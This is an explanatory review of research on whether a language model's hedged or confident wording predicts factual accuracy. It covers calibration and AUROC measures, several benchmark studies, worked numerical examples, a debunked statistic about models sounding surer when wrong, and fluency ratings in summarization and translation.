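# Does a language model's confident tone signal factual accuracy?

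## What confident tone, calibration and accuracy mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to answer factual questions and summarise long documents. The output usually reads well whether or not it is true, so readers look for other cues to accuracy. An obvious one is tone, or how sure the text sounds. Researchers have tested how reliable this cue is, and understanding their results requires distinguishing a few terms that people often treat as the same in everyday speech.

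Take the question of when the Suez Canal opened. A model might answer it in any of these ways:

- "The Suez Canal opened in 1869."
- "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869."
- "The Suez Canal definitely opened in 1869."

The top answer is a plain assertion. "I think" is a hedge, which weakens the commitment to a claim, and "definitely" is a booster, which strengthens it. Both are called epistemic markers.

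A reader cannot tell for certain from the wording of any of the three sentences whether it is true. If 1869 is replaced with 1859, the year digging began, all three become false but sound exactly as sure as before. Wording can still carry statistical information. If a model's "I think" answers turn out wrong more often than its unhedged ones, the hedge is worth noticing, even though some hedged answers will be right. The plain assertion is the hardest to interpret, because the lack of a hedge suggests confidence only if the speaker hedges when in doubt. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore treat the absence of a hedge as a marker whose meaning researchers have to measure, just as they would for "perhaps".

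### Four things that can come apart

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds to a reader. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) call it external certainty in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* and distinguish it from the model's internal certainty, which ordinary users never see.

Internal confidence is an estimate of how strongly a model favors an answer. A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) it produces, and researchers can derive a confidence score from those probabilities. They can also ask the model the same question many times and measure how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a widely used measure, scores the spread of meanings among the answers. Liu and Cohan sample further answers, use another model to find the share that contradict the original sentence, and subtract that share from one. If two out of ten further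 answers contradict "the canal opened in 1869", internal confidence in the sentence is 0.8.

Accuracy is also separate from internal confidence. A model that gives the same wrong date ten times out of ten has an internal confidence of 1.0 in a false answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls such cases "honest mistakes" and argues that only more knowledge can remove them. It proposes the more modest aim of faithful calibration, which it calls "faithful uncertainty": the wording should match the internal confidence, whether or not the answer is true. It would also reserve the word "hallucination" for errors delivered without suitable qualification. This redefinition is of limited help to someone checking facts, because a date introduced with "I think" can still be wrong, and even perfectly faithful wording would flag only the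 errors on questions where the model's answers vary.

An accurate summary can mean one whose claims are true or one that matches its source. Suppose a medical article reports that a drug may reduce relapses, and a model's summary says that the drug reduces relapses. Wording a claim more confidently than the source does is called certainty inflation. Even if later trials show that the drug does reduce relapses, the summary still misreports the article. A summary can also match its source by repeating a confident false claim word for word. A reviewer therefore has to know which kind of accuracy is at stake before asking whether tone predicts it.

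### How researchers measure tone

The cheapest method is to count markers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lays out a typical set of rules. Its hedge list includes "might", "perhaps", "unclear" and every form of "seem"; its booster list includes "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly". The program drops a match if "not", "never" or another negation occurs within the three words before it, so "not clearly" does not count as a boost. (It does not count as a hedge either, though a reader would probably hear one.)

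Word lists run into trouble because the same phrase does different work in different sentences. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You Should Probably Read This*, imagine a doctor who tells a patient "I think you need surgery immediately!" They take "I think" to signal an uncertain diagnosis, and they also expect many patients to take the sentence seriously without a second thought. They even file "clearly" under weasel words, the expressions that dress up an unsupported claim, while *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* counts it as a booster. The neural networks that Katerenchuk and Levitan trained to find uncertain sentences in Wikipedia articles reached an F1 score of about 70 out of 100. (F1 penalises both false alarms and misses.)

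A tool that detected every hedge would still miss much of a text's tone. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained annotators to rate the certainty of scientific findings from news stories and research abstracts on a six-point scale. The number of hedges in a sentence correlated only moderately with its rating (r = 0.55), which leaves roughly 70% of the variation in rated certainty unexplained. For example, the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" conveys plenty of doubt but contains no hedge from the standard list. Ratings also depended on what was uncertain. Uncertainty about whether something happens at all lowered them sharply, while vagueness about a quantity, as in "approximately 250 individuals", hardly changed them. Counting hedges would therefore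 make a summary full of "about" and "roughly" seem far more tentative than a person would find it.

Expressed certainty is by definition what readers hear, so human ratings are the standard for judging every other method. But these ratings are noisy. After several rounds of training, Pei and Jurgens's annotators reached an agreement of 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to score 10,000 model-written sentences from 0 to 100, with five scores for each sentence. They kept only scores within one standard deviation of the average that reliable workers had given for the intended level of confidence, which left about a quarter of the 50,000 scores. The resulting averages look clean partly because this filter removed disagreement. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that "I believe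 the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% to one person and 70% to another.

Classifiers can be trained to imitate such ratings. Pei and Jurgens adapted SciBERT, a language model pre-trained on scientific papers, and its predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.63. A regression on the frequency of each hedge word had no predictive power on the same test sentences. Tao and colleagues trained a small model to score a sentence's linguistic confidence, meaning how sure it sounds. The model's typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt.

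GPT-5 was acting there as a model judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to score tone. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which examines how certainty changes when models rewrite text, reports better results for a judge built on GPT-5.4-mini. That judge agreed with people about as well as one randomly chosen person agrees with another, while Pei and Jurgens's classifiers were too erratic to replace a human rater. The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because Tao and colleagues tested their classifier on the kind of sentence it had trained on, whereas Pei and Jurgens's classifiers were tested on unfamiliar text. Ghafouri and colleagues measured this difference directly. They found that the original Pei and Jurgens model had a standardised error of 0.83 on its own type of material and between 1.56 and 2.31 on newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and two other kinds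 of text.

A judge's scores also depend on its instructions. Under the judge prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a sentence scores towards 100 if it has no hedging language or is a short, decisive answer, so a plain assertion counts as nearly certain. Papers are even less consistent in how they score refusals to answer. Tao and colleagues told their workers to give refusals a score of 0, while *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs its judge to give the maximum score for decisiveness when an answer "punts the question". "I cannot answer that" can therefore get the lowest score in one paper and the highest in another, so average tone scores from different papers cannot be compared without checking how each handled refusals.

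### Calibration and discrimination

Once tone has become a number, researchers can set it against the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is the agreement between the two: of all the answers that sound 80% sure, 80% should be right. The usual score is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

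$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in the bin, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means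 it is no better than chance. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) points out that a value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to get the higher scores.

Papers don't all use "calibration" to mean the same thing. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses it for the ranking property, so a claim that a model is "well calibrated" may refer to either property. Scores also depend on how abstentions are treated. Tao and colleagues leave them out when they compute ECE but count them as zero confidence for AUROC, so a model can improve its ranking score by declining questions it would have got wrong.

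### A worked example

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions. It words 80 answers as plain assertions, of which 60 are correct, and hedges the other 20, of which 8 are correct. A reader takes each assertion to be 95% sure and each hedged answer to be 50% sure. (All of these numbers are invented.) Assertions are right 75% of the time and hedged answers 40% of the time, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.8\times|0.75-0.95| + 0.2\times|0.40-0.50| = 0.16+0.02 = 0.18.$$

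AUROC compares each of the 68 correct answers with each of the 32 wrong ones, which makes 2,176 pairs. In 720 pairs, the correct answer is an assertion and the wrong one has a hedge, which is the right order. In 1,296 pairs, both answers are assertions or both have a hedge, and these ties count half. AUROC is (720 + 648) / 2,176, or about 0.63.

In this example, hedged answers are wrong more often than assertions, 60% of the time compared with 25%. A person who checks only the 20 hedged answers finds 12 errors, whereas 20 answers picked at random would contain six or seven on average. But that person misses the other 20 of the 32 errors, which are all in the assertions.

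If a reader of the same answers has learned from experience to treat assertions as 75% likely to be right and hedges as 40%, the ECE is exactly zero. AUROC is still 0.63, and checking the hedged answers still finds 12 of the 32 errors. The ECE of a tone therefore depends partly on how much confidence readers infer from each wording, while AUROC depends only on the order in which they rank the wordings.

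In this example, a reader who takes the tone at face value does worse than one who ignores it, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. The reader who takes assertions as 95% likely to be correct and hedges as 50% scores 0.232, while a reader who ignores tone and assumes 68% for every answer scores 0.218. The experienced reader scores 0.198, because the hedges are useful, but only to someone who first discounts the assertions.

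The reader who assumes 68% throughout is also perfectly calibrated, but has an AUROC of 0.5, which means their confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Yona and colleagues similarly warn that a model that hedges every answer equally may match its own error rate on average and still give no signal about any single answer.

A model can also rank its answers well but be badly calibrated. In a two-answer example from Lamb and colleagues, a model gives the wrong answer a confidence of 0.90 and the right one 0.99, so its ranking is perfect but it is grossly overconfident. In a larger, more realistic example, the model again gets 68 of 100 answers right. It writes "definitely" in 70 answers, of which 66 are correct, and "probably" in the other 30, of which only 2 are correct. If readers take "definitely" to mean 99% and "probably" to mean 80%, the model sounds too sure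 in both groups, and ECE rises to 0.25. Yet AUROC is 0.92, and checking the 30 "probably" answers catches 28 of the 32 errors. This model is therefore much more useful than the previous one for deciding which answers to check, despite its poor calibration.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares two confidence signals in small Qwen2.5 models. The first is the models' rating of their own confidence on a five-label scale, converted into probabilities, and the second is agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, self-rated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, because it stayed near the overall success rate. But it had half the resolution, a measure of how much the share of correct answers differs from one confidence level to another.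 ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A third signal, read from the models' internal activations, had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10 on the same answers.

A model's confidence scores can rank its answers fairly well even when they are poorly calibrated. Tao and colleagues tested token probabilities, a form of internal confidence, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.85, close to the worst possible score of 1, but the AUROC was a respectable 0.74. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) likewise reports that the best-calibrated methods are not necessarily the best at picking out correct answers.

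An AUROC of 0.74 is well above chance, but a confidence signal with that score can still leave many right and wrong answers mixed together. Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, across a variety of confidence signals. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and that share falls below 5% only when the AUROC is about 0.95 or higher.

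## Tests of wording against correct answers

To test whether wording ranks answers as well as that simulated model's signal did, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, convert the wording of each reply into a number, and check whether right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones. Tao and colleagues did this with an ordinary prompt and again with an instruction to hedge. The ordinary prompt is more relevant to everyday use because it produces the tone people get when they simply ask a question.

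### One-sentence answers to factual questions

Tao and colleagues first needed sentences whose tone people had rated. They gave 200 SimpleQA questions, with the correct answers, to four commercial models: GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model worded each answer in 50 ways, ten at each of five levels of confidence. One question was about how old Ken Noda was when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House. A sentence from the top level is "Ken Noda received the White House invitation when he was exactly 20", and one from further down is "Maybe Ken Noda was 20 years old at that event". The lowest level consists of refusals. Since the answer stays the same, differences in the raters' scores should come from the wording.

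After filtering out stray scores, the researchers had a test set of 1,622 sentences with at least three usable ratings each. To score tone, they trained a small model they call a mapper, which combines a compact language model, DistilRoBERTa, with a final layer that keeps the output between 0 and 1. The mapper, trained on human scores, is typically off by about 7 points, compared with about 9 for a version trained only on the level each sentence was meant to express. It can score a full run of SimpleQA answers in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 takes about 11 minutes.

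The test set contains 988 sentences from the "moderate" level but only 64 from the "high" level, where plain assertions belong. The mapper has therefore been tested least in the range where most answers from a model that rarely hedges would fall. In the published examples, five raters gave between 70 and 85 to a plain statement that two people first met in South Carolina, and between 85 and 95 to a sentence beginning "I'm positive that". People evidently hear a plain assertion as fairly sure, but less sure than one that explicitly expresses certainty.

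The main experiment covered ten models from 2024 and 2025. All ten answered SimpleQA, and three of them also answered NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, and 1,000 questions from PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame. The sets differ a lot in difficulty: GPT-5-mini got about 20% right on SimpleQA and nearly 60% on NQ-Open. The ordinary prompt requested a full answer of at most one sentence. The hedging prompt added that a model uncertain of its answer should "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". These are the SimpleQA results:

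| Model | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, hedging prompt | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, hedging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.484 | 0.342 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.694 | 0.797 | 0.614 | 0.326 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.542 | 0.196 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.700 | 0.434 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.510 | 0.697 | 0.297 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.471 | 0.467 |
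| gpt-oss-20b | 0.504 | 0.659 | 0.727 | 0.542 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.717 | 0.502 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.497 | 0.573 | 0.578 | 0.431 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.474 | 0.562 | 0.663 | 0.630 |

With the ordinary prompt, seven of the ten models score between 0.47 and 0.55. For GPT-5, choosing the more confident-sounding answer works no better than chance. Oddly, the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano do much better than GPT-5.

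The hedging prompt raises every model's AUROC, and the average goes from 0.56 to 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4 gains the most, while GPT-5 hardly changes on either measure. So one added sentence can make some models' wording informative, but a user cannot assume it will work on the model they use.

A good score on one question set doesn't guarantee a good score on another either. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini scored 0.759 on SimpleQA but only 0.543 on NQ-Open and 0.567 on PopQA. gpt-oss-120b had the worst score of the ten models on SimpleQA, but it scored 0.634 on NQ-Open and 0.679 on PopQA, higher than both other models tested on those sets.

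Tao and colleagues obtained the GPT-5 figures at the model's lowest reasoning setting, where it answers without first generating intermediate text. At the default setting, it produced roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question, and both its default wording and its prompted hedging became substantially more informative. They also ran Claude and Qwen with reasoning switched off and the gpt-oss models with it set low. The near-chance scores therefore come from answers given with little or no reasoning, and the same models may hedge more usefully when they reason first.

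### How refusals enter the scores

With instructions to hedge, Claude Sonnet 4 had a high AUROC of 0.818, but this may overstate how informative its tone is. Tao and colleagues gave every refusal a confidence of zero when they computed AUROC, so part of the score may come from refusals rather than tone.

Their grader, GPT-5-mini, sorted replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Hedging did not change whether an answer counted as correct or incorrect. "I don't know" counted as not attempted, and so did some replies that a reader might not think of as refusals. For instance, if the right figure was 120,000, "around 100k" counted as not attempted because it neither confirmed nor contradicted that figure. Any reply that the grader failed to grade properly also went into this category.

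If a model answers 100 questions in the same flat tone and gets 40 right, its AUROC is 0.5. If it instead declines 30 of the 60 questions it would have got wrong and words the rest as before, its AUROC rises to 0.75, because every correct answer now outranks the 30 refusals and ties with the 30 remaining errors. Among the answers the model does give, tone still doesn't distinguish the correct ones from the errors.

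More generally, let $d$ be the share of unsuccessful replies that are refusals, and let $a$ be the AUROC among the answers the model actually gave. If refusals count as failures with zero confidence, the reported AUROC is

$$A = d + (1-d)\,a.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4 with the hedging prompt, $A$ is 0.818. If a quarter of its unsuccessful replies were refusals, the wording of its actual answers would have an AUROC of 0.76. The AUROC would be 0.64 if half were refusals, and 0.5, no better than chance, if 64% were. The results tables don't include the number of refusals or an AUROC without them, so it is unclear which of these cases is closest to the truth.

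Refusals might also explain why GPT-5-mini did so well with the ordinary prompt. Its 0.759 on SimpleQA could come entirely from declining if refusals made up 52% of its unsuccessful replies. This is only a guess, but its much lower score on the easier NQ-Open questions would fit, since a model has less reason to decline there. Refusals could have added little to GPT-5's score of 0.504, unless its tone was misleading among the answers it gave and refusals offset this.

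Claude Sonnet 4's drop in ECE from 0.542 to 0.196 could reflect softer wording, fewer wrong answers, or both. Tao and colleagues left refusals out of the calculation. If a model declines many questions it would have got wrong, it has a higher success rate on the rest, so its confidence looks better calibrated even if its tone is unchanged.

Refusals are still useful to someone asking a single question, because "I don't know" is an honest and very visible signal. They are less useful to someone reading a finished page of claims, because the page leaves out any claim the model declined to make.

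Tao and colleagues also tried to train a model to hedge better without being asked. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and sampled ten answers to each of 200 SimpleQA questions. They measured how much the meanings of those answers varied, converted the result into one of five confidence levels, and paired each question with 40 sentences written at the matching level. Training on the resulting 8,000 pairs raised the model's AUROC with the ordinary prompt from 0.479 to 0.577 on other SimpleQA questions, and from 0.501 to 0.733 on NQ-Open. The original model with the hedging prompt scored 0.663 on SimpleQA and 0.565 on NQ-Open, so training beat the hedging prompt only on NQ-Open.

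The NQ-Open result is encouraging because none of the training questions came from that set. But the sentences for the lowest confidence level were refusals, so the model learned when to decline as well as how to hedge, and both skills raise the AUROC.

### Whether a marker keeps its meaning

All of the scores so far depend on how people interpret a phrase. A model could use phrases differently from people and still be informative, as long as it used them consistently. If answers with "fairly certain" were right 60% of the time on every topic, anyone who knew this could use the phrase to judge how likely an answer was to be right, even though most people would take it to mean a higher probability.

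Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this possibility. They set aside the ordinary meaning of a marker and defined its confidence as the accuracy observed when a model uses it. For a marker $W$, a question set $D$ and a model $M$,

$$\mathrm{Conf}(W,D,M)=\frac{\text{correct answers from } M \text{ on } D \text{ that contain } W}{\text{all answers from } M \text{ on } D \text{ that contain } W}.$$

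They computed this for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The seven question sets covered general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law, and all had yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. They instructed each model to put its answer first and then add exactly one epistemic marker. They put replies without a marker in a separate group.

The researchers learned each marker's value from one part of a question set and used it to predict accuracy on another part. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.2 percentage points. When they applied values learned on one set to a different set, the average error more than doubled, to 17.7 points. Errors between sets ranged from 10.4 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 24.8 for Mistral-7B. GPT-4o's error rose relatively little, from 8.6 points to 11.8.

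If a confidence marker such as "I'm fairly certain" accompanies answers that are right 70% of the time on average, the typical spread between question sets would be about 16 percentage points. Those answers could easily be right 85% of the time on one topic and 55% on another. Much of this variation follows the difficulty of the questions. On average, a marker's accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy on the same question set. The model does not switch to weaker markers often enough on harder questions to keep each marker's accuracy constant.

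Liu and colleagues found that the phrases' order of reliability also changes between question sets. Across pairs of sets, the average rank correlation between marker values was only 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37. The order matters to someone deciding which answers to check, because if it stayed the same, "almost certain" answers would still be safer than "possibly" answers, even if they were less reliable in law than in mathematics.

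Sampling noise could produce this result, because a marker that appears ten times gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with markers that occurred at least 100 times. The average correlation stayed at 0.21, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was slightly negative. The order tended to be more stable in stronger models, but seven models are too few to be confident of that pattern.

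Even within a single question set, where the error was low, the markers GPT-4o used most often were almost interchangeable as guides to accuracy. The values of markers it used at least 100 times had a standard deviation of about 7% of the mean. If answers with the average marker were right 80% of the time, most other markers would be within about six points of that. Values this similar can be well calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

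Liu and colleagues see a further failure in that only 4 of 49 combinations of model and question set included a marker whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. That seems too harsh. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so even answers given with a perfectly honest "I have no idea" should be right about half the time. If answers with a given marker were right only 10% of the time, the marker would be excellent evidence for the opposite answer.

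### Learning marker values from right and wrong answers

Someone who doesn't have a model's track record can start with human ratings of phrases. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects these from psychology studies going back to 1967 and gives a probability for each of 115 phrases, based on an average of 336 ratings per phrase. "Definite" is 0.99, "very likely" 0.85, "likely" 0.66, "possible" 0.46 and "unlikely" 0.20. Oddly, "don't know" is 0.43, while Tao and colleagues give a refusal 0.

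The researchers prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer questions in a conversational tone, using phrases from a supplied list. They converted the phrases into numbers with the human table, averaged the numbers if an answer contained several phrases, and used the result to predict which answers were right. The AUROC was above chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, GPT-4o's wording scored about five points higher than two measures of internal confidence.

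The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that wrong answers tended to be worded more confidently than correct ones.

Duan and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a mismatch between what people mean by a phrase and the model's state when it produces it. Their remedy, called VOCAL, discards the human values and learns new ones from the model's record. It works as follows:

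1. The researchers give the model 300 questions from each question set, with the prompt that elicits markers. They record the markers in each answer and whether the answer was right.
2. They give each marker $i$ an adjustable value $c_i$ between 0 and 1. The confidence of a whole answer, $c_y$, is the average of the values of its markers.
3. An optimiser adjusts the values to reduce a penalty, which for each answer is $-z\log c_y-(1-z)\log(1-c_y)$. Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer in very sure wording costs a lot, and so does a right answer in very doubtful wording.
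4. A second penalty, $\gamma\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(c_i-c_j)^2$, pulls similar phrases towards similar values. $W_{ij}$ measures how alike two phrases are and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. This is meant to steady the values of rare markers, for which there is little evidence.
5. The result is a fixed table. To score a new answer, one looks up its markers and averages their values, without running the model again.

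When each answer contains only one marker, VOCAL without its second penalty gives the same result as the measure that Liu and colleagues use. If "almost certain" is the only marker in each of 30 answers, and 20 of them are right, the value that minimises the first penalty is 20/30, or 0.67, which is the observed accuracy. VOCAL also divides credit among markers when an answer contains several, and smooths between similar phrases.

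The smoothing is crude because, by default, it compares the spelling of phrases rather than their meaning. It measures similarity by the overlap between two phrases' "3-grams", which for one-word markers can only mean runs of three letters. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of six such runs, so the method treats them as similar and pulls their values together, while "likely" and "probable" share none. This effect is weak at the chosen setting, so the harm may be slight.

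Learning the values raised GPT-4o's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.41 to around 0.6, with smaller gains on other sets. In six published comparisons with methods that also need only one answer per question, VOCAL scored between 0.573 and 0.717 and had the highest score in five. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model, scored slightly higher in the sixth. Even the best of VOCAL's scores is only about as high as the 0.71 in Yona and colleagues' simulation, where filtering out most errors also removed half of the correct answers.

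For GPT-4o on SciQ, the learned value of "almost certain" is 0.68 and that of "very likely" is only 0.36, although people rate them at 0.92 and 0.85. The learned value of "likely" is exactly 0. The researchers take this as evidence that models and people use these words differently.

Some of this may simply reflect too little data. In the same table, "because", "can", "typically" and four other phrases have exactly the same value as "very likely", 0.355. Eight expressions are very unlikely to be equally informative to three decimal places. Each probably occurred in only a handful of answers, which gave the method little evidence. A value of exactly 0 or 1 would also be expected for a marker that appeared only a few times, always with the same outcome. Duan and colleagues found that AUROC rose from about 0.52 to 0.60 as they increased the training data from 100 to 500 answers, so the quantity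 of data clearly matters.

In the tables for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a phrase's value can differ widely between subjects. "Not completely confident" has a value of 0.76 on SciQ and 0.003 on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. On MedQA, "likely" has a value of 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008. Some of this variation must also be noise, but it is consistent with the unstable rankings that Liu and colleagues found for markers with plenty of data. Values seem to transfer better between models answering the same questions. When Duan and colleagues learned values from one model's SciQ answers and applied them to another's, AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.72.

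In one of their failure cases, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly recommended looking into sunlight to bring on a sneeze, but began with "I'm not completely confident, but I think". In another, it gave a wrong diagnosis on a medical exam question, describing itself as "fairly confident" and the condition as "most likely" due to an autoimmune disease. The question included the phrase "the most likely underlying cause", so the model may have simply repeated "most likely" from it. A program that counts markers cannot distinguish such repetition from a judgement about likelihood.

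### The claim that models sound surer when they are wrong

People often claim that models are 34% more likely to use confident language when they are wrong than when they are right, and they usually credit the figure to MIT. This claim goes further than any of the findings above. Yaseen gives a typical version in *Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong*, a post on a site for software developers, listing "definitely", "certainly" and "without question" as examples of confident language. The post cites no study for the figure and mentions MIT only in connection with Thermometer, a tool that corrects overconfident models.

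Searches found no primary source for the figure, only related work that measured other things. MIT researchers have presented a method for detecting confident but incorrect answers, but confidence there means internal confidence, measured by whether a model repeatedly gives the same answer, and not how often it writes "definitely". UC Irvine (2025) announced a study which found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of model output, which is a result about readers. Either could have contributed to the rumour, but that is speculation. The figure can't count as evidence until someone produces the original data.

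The idea behind it can still be tested. Suppose boosters appear in a share $p$ of right answers and in $1.34p$ of wrong ones, and that the presence of a booster is all a reader has to go on. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=0.5+\frac{p-1.34p}{2}=0.5-0.17p.$$

If half of right answers contained a booster, AUROC would be 0.415, a clear reversal. If only one in ten did, it would be 0.483, which is hard to distinguish from chance. So scores near 0.5 rule out a strong reversal in models that use boosters often, but not a slight one in models that seldom use them.

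The ten models that Tao and colleagues tested on SimpleQA show no general reversal with the ordinary prompt. The lowest AUROC is 0.474, for gpt-oss-120b, and that model is well above 0.5 on the other two question sets. Refusals raise AUROC, so they could hide a mild reversal among the answers a model did give. If a tenth of GPT-5's unsuccessful replies were refusals, its overall 0.504 would imply 0.449 for the rest. The clearest reversal in these studies is GPT-4o's 0.41 on school mathematics. That is one result out of eight, and the prompt made the model use markers.

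Yaseen's post also claims that a model makes things up "with no change in tone whatsoever". This contradicts the 34% claim, because a model that uses more confident language when it is wrong has changed its tone. The benchmark results are much closer to the claim of unchanged tone.

The distinction matters for the advice that accompanies the figure, which is to verify claims with absolute language first. Suppose a text makes 100 claims, 25 of them wrong, and boosters appear in 20% of the true ones. If the 34% figure were correct, about 22 claims would contain a booster, and about seven of those would be wrong. The error rate among them would be 31%, compared with 25% for claims picked at random. So even if the figure were correct, it would justify only a slight preference for checking the boosted claims, and 18 of the 25 errors would be in claims without boosters.

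### From single facts to long text

In the experiments by Tao and colleagues, each answer is one sentence with one fact to check, so it is clear which claim the mapper's score applies to. In longer writing, this is much less clear. For example, in "The drug, which regulators probably approved in 2019, reduces relapses in adults", the hedge applies only to the date, but a program that scores whole sentences will also lower the score for the effect on relapses. A writer may also open a paragraph with "early results suggest" and then state five findings flatly. A person would probably apply that doubt to all five, but a sentence-by-sentence score would miss it.

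Averaging the markers in an answer, as Duan and colleagues do, makes the problem worse in longer texts. A solution to a mathematics problem might contain a "definitely" about an easy addition and an "I think" about the step that decides the result, and averaging gives both equal weight. This could be one reason why GPT-4o's wording failed to signal accuracy on GSM8K, where problems take several steps, though nobody has shown that it is. Liu and colleagues kept their answers brief because they accept that marker values do not carry over directly to long-form text.

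A question set also tests a model on facts it may not have learned. SimpleQA is hard enough that GPT-5-mini gets about four in five questions wrong or leaves them unanswered. A model writing an essay can more easily keep to familiar facts, and one writing a summary has the facts in front of it. Errors in a summary will often be distortions of the source, such as a wrong number or a missing condition. These benchmarks don't test whether a model's wording signals such errors better or worse than it signals gaps in the model's memory.

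Hedges in a summary can also come from the source. If researchers write that a treatment "may" work, a faithful summary repeats the "may". The word then reflects the researchers' doubt about the treatment and doesn't indicate whether the model copied the claim correctly. A SimpleQA question comes with no source to copy from, so a hedge in the answer almost certainly means that the answer might be wrong.

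## Fluent prose and factual accuracy

When a text has no hedges, a reader may judge it by how well it reads. Researchers use "fluent" in two senses. It can mean that a text is grammatical, natural and easy to follow, or that its words are predictable to a language model, which is measured by perplexity. Perplexity is usually the better guide to accuracy, though readers can't see it and it fails on some kinds of error.

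### Polish as people rate it

Since long before chat assistants existed, machine translation (MT) researchers have rated translations separately for fluency, meaning how natural the output is, and adequacy, meaning how well it preserves the meaning of the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) point out in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a person can rate fluency from the translation alone, but can judge adequacy only by comparing it with the source. Their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", leaves open whose proposal it was. A translation that makes it Mohan's may read perfectly, and a reader without the original would have no reason to suspect an addition. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) includes a worse case, in which a Spanish sentence about several small screens becomes "There were several girls in glasses."

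Early work on neural summarization also rated fluency separately from faithfulness to the source. In *MeanSum* (2018), which summarized eight customer reviews at a time, workers saw the reviews when they rated how well a summary reflected them, but not when they rated its fluency. The judges in *HighRES* (2019) also rated fluency from the summary alone, and *SummEval* (2020) asked for separate scores for fluency and consistency with the source. Some newer studies use a model as the judge and tell it explicitly to keep the two separate. The judge's instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) include "Do not penalize false, implausible, or unsupported claims when judging fluency."

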